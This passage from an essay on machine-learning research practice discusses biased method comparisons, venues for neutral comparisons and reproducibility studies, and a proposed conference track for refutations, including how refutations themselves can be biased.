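A table of best scores would show the tree ahead by four points, but a user who tries only one setting should choose nearest neighbours. Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons of language-processing models. The curve doesn't include settings that authors tried but left out, and it doesn't correct for choosing settings on the test data.

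Lange and colleagues suggest that journals also encourage a section on how the inventors created their method, including the trial and error. This would expose hidden hyperparameters, such as the tree's rule for choosing questions.

Recommendations alone seem to change little. In the SMOTE literature, Intharah and colleagues found that the share of studies without a significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. A 2006 guide had set out a testing procedure, a free program had implemented it, and reviewers had come to expect it. Over the same period, the share of studies that chose the new method's settings, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data rose from 36% to 54%. No standard tool or benchmark prevented this. In one study, the authors selected their own method's configuration from 294 options and SMOTE's from two. A significance test doesn't correct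 for this, because it is calculated from the scores that were already selected.

### Places to publish tests of existing methods

Some journals now invite comparisons that introduce no new method. Buchka and colleagues name *Genome Biology*, which published their study, as one that had begun to recognise neutral comparisons as research contributions in their own right. They hope this will relieve the pressure to keep producing new methods. In 2024 the *Biometrical Journal* published a special collection on neutral comparison studies. According to Lange and colleagues, the journal is also one of very few in statistics that check whether the submitted code reproduces the results.

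A special collection doesn't necessarily change what a journal publishes the rest of the time. In the survey by Lange and colleagues, which left out special issues, 6 of 57 articles in the *Biometrical Journal* dealt only with existing methods, compared with 3 of 58 in *Statistics in Medicine*. Nearly all of these articles appeared in 2023, before the collection, so repeating the survey could show whether the share has grown.

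NeurIPS has had a separate track for data sets and benchmarks since 2021. A newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) calls it the "Evaluations and Datasets" track. Researchers can submit a comparison there without proposing a new method, but the track doesn't require them to be neutral.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Pineau started at ICLR in 2018, invites researchers to test published claims. The call for *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* also welcomed studies of whether a claim holds beyond the original paper's experiments. *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge had become an official track at NeurIPS, its first at a major machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS organisers describe this as an experiment in their *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The conference opens on 6 December 2026, so it is too early for evidence of an effect.

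Smaller conferences run similar tracks. The 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information-retrieval conference, did not require a successful reproduction and excluded authors who wanted to reproduce their own experiments. This secures independence but loses expertise, since the people who know the method best can't take part as authors. The 2026 *Second Call for Reproducibility Papers* from RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, invited analyses of earlier work with alternative competing methods. Work of this kind showed simple methods beating neural recommenders in 2019. But RecSys no longer accepts papers on research methodology in this track, so they now have to compete in the main track.

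Researchers have fewer places to publish ideas that failed. NeurIPS accepts negative results, and two workshop series for them, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, began in 2020. A workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a conference paper, so the reward for writing up a failure remains small.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went further in a position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They argued that reviewers can't catch every error, because NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025 and gives reviewers only a few weeks. Conferences also lack the editorial boards that journals use to correct or retract papers. In the proposed track, reviewers would judge critiques of influential papers, and the original authors could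 take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion, as when a learned equation solver consistently beats a slow numerical one.

Critics often publish on blogs or social media, where reviewers don't check the criticism and readers of the original paper may never see it. In one of the paper's examples, Keller Jordan found that the inventors of a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned competitor. Jordan reported this only on Twitter because he believed other researchers would not value a paper about it. The NeurIPS reproducibility track is a step towards the proposal, but its name suggests the narrower purpose that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to avoid.

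Large refutations can already succeed without a special track. The 2019 study of neural recommenders won a best-paper award at RecSys. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three of the people behind the proposal, won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS for arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities were largely an effect of the chosen metrics. Modest corrections like Jordan's get less recognition, and a track that wants to be high-profile may not favour them either.

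#### Refutations can be biased too

A critic who hopes for a striking failure has as much freedom to bias a comparison as an inventor who hopes for a win. The critic can choose data sets that don't suit the method, stop tuning it early, or accept a crash that its inventors would have fixed. If journals publish failures more readily than confirmations, they will also select mistaken reports of failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 64 of every 100 published successes were real. Suppose other teams retest 100 such successes, correctly refute 80% of the 36 false ones and wrongly refute 20% of the 64 real ones. About 29 refutations will be correct and 13 will be wrong, which makes 31% of them wrong. If careful tests wrongly refute only 5% of the real successes, the share of wrong refutations falls to 10%.

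Critics can also have a stake. Schaeffer and colleagues cite five main examples of contested research to support their case, and in three of them the critics include people who co-wrote the proposal. Their criticism may be right in all three, but a neutral party would have to judge it. Letting the original authors respond helps because they are the most likely to notice that a critic has set up their method badly, though they also have the strongest motive to explain away a real failure.

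Reviewers could reduce both biases by accepting a retest based on its plan, as with a registered report, before anyone knows whether the method will fail. The method's inventors could advise on settings in advance, and the journal would publish a confirmation as readily as a refutation. But readers would have to value papers reporting that a method works about as well as its inventors claimed, and such papers attract little attention.
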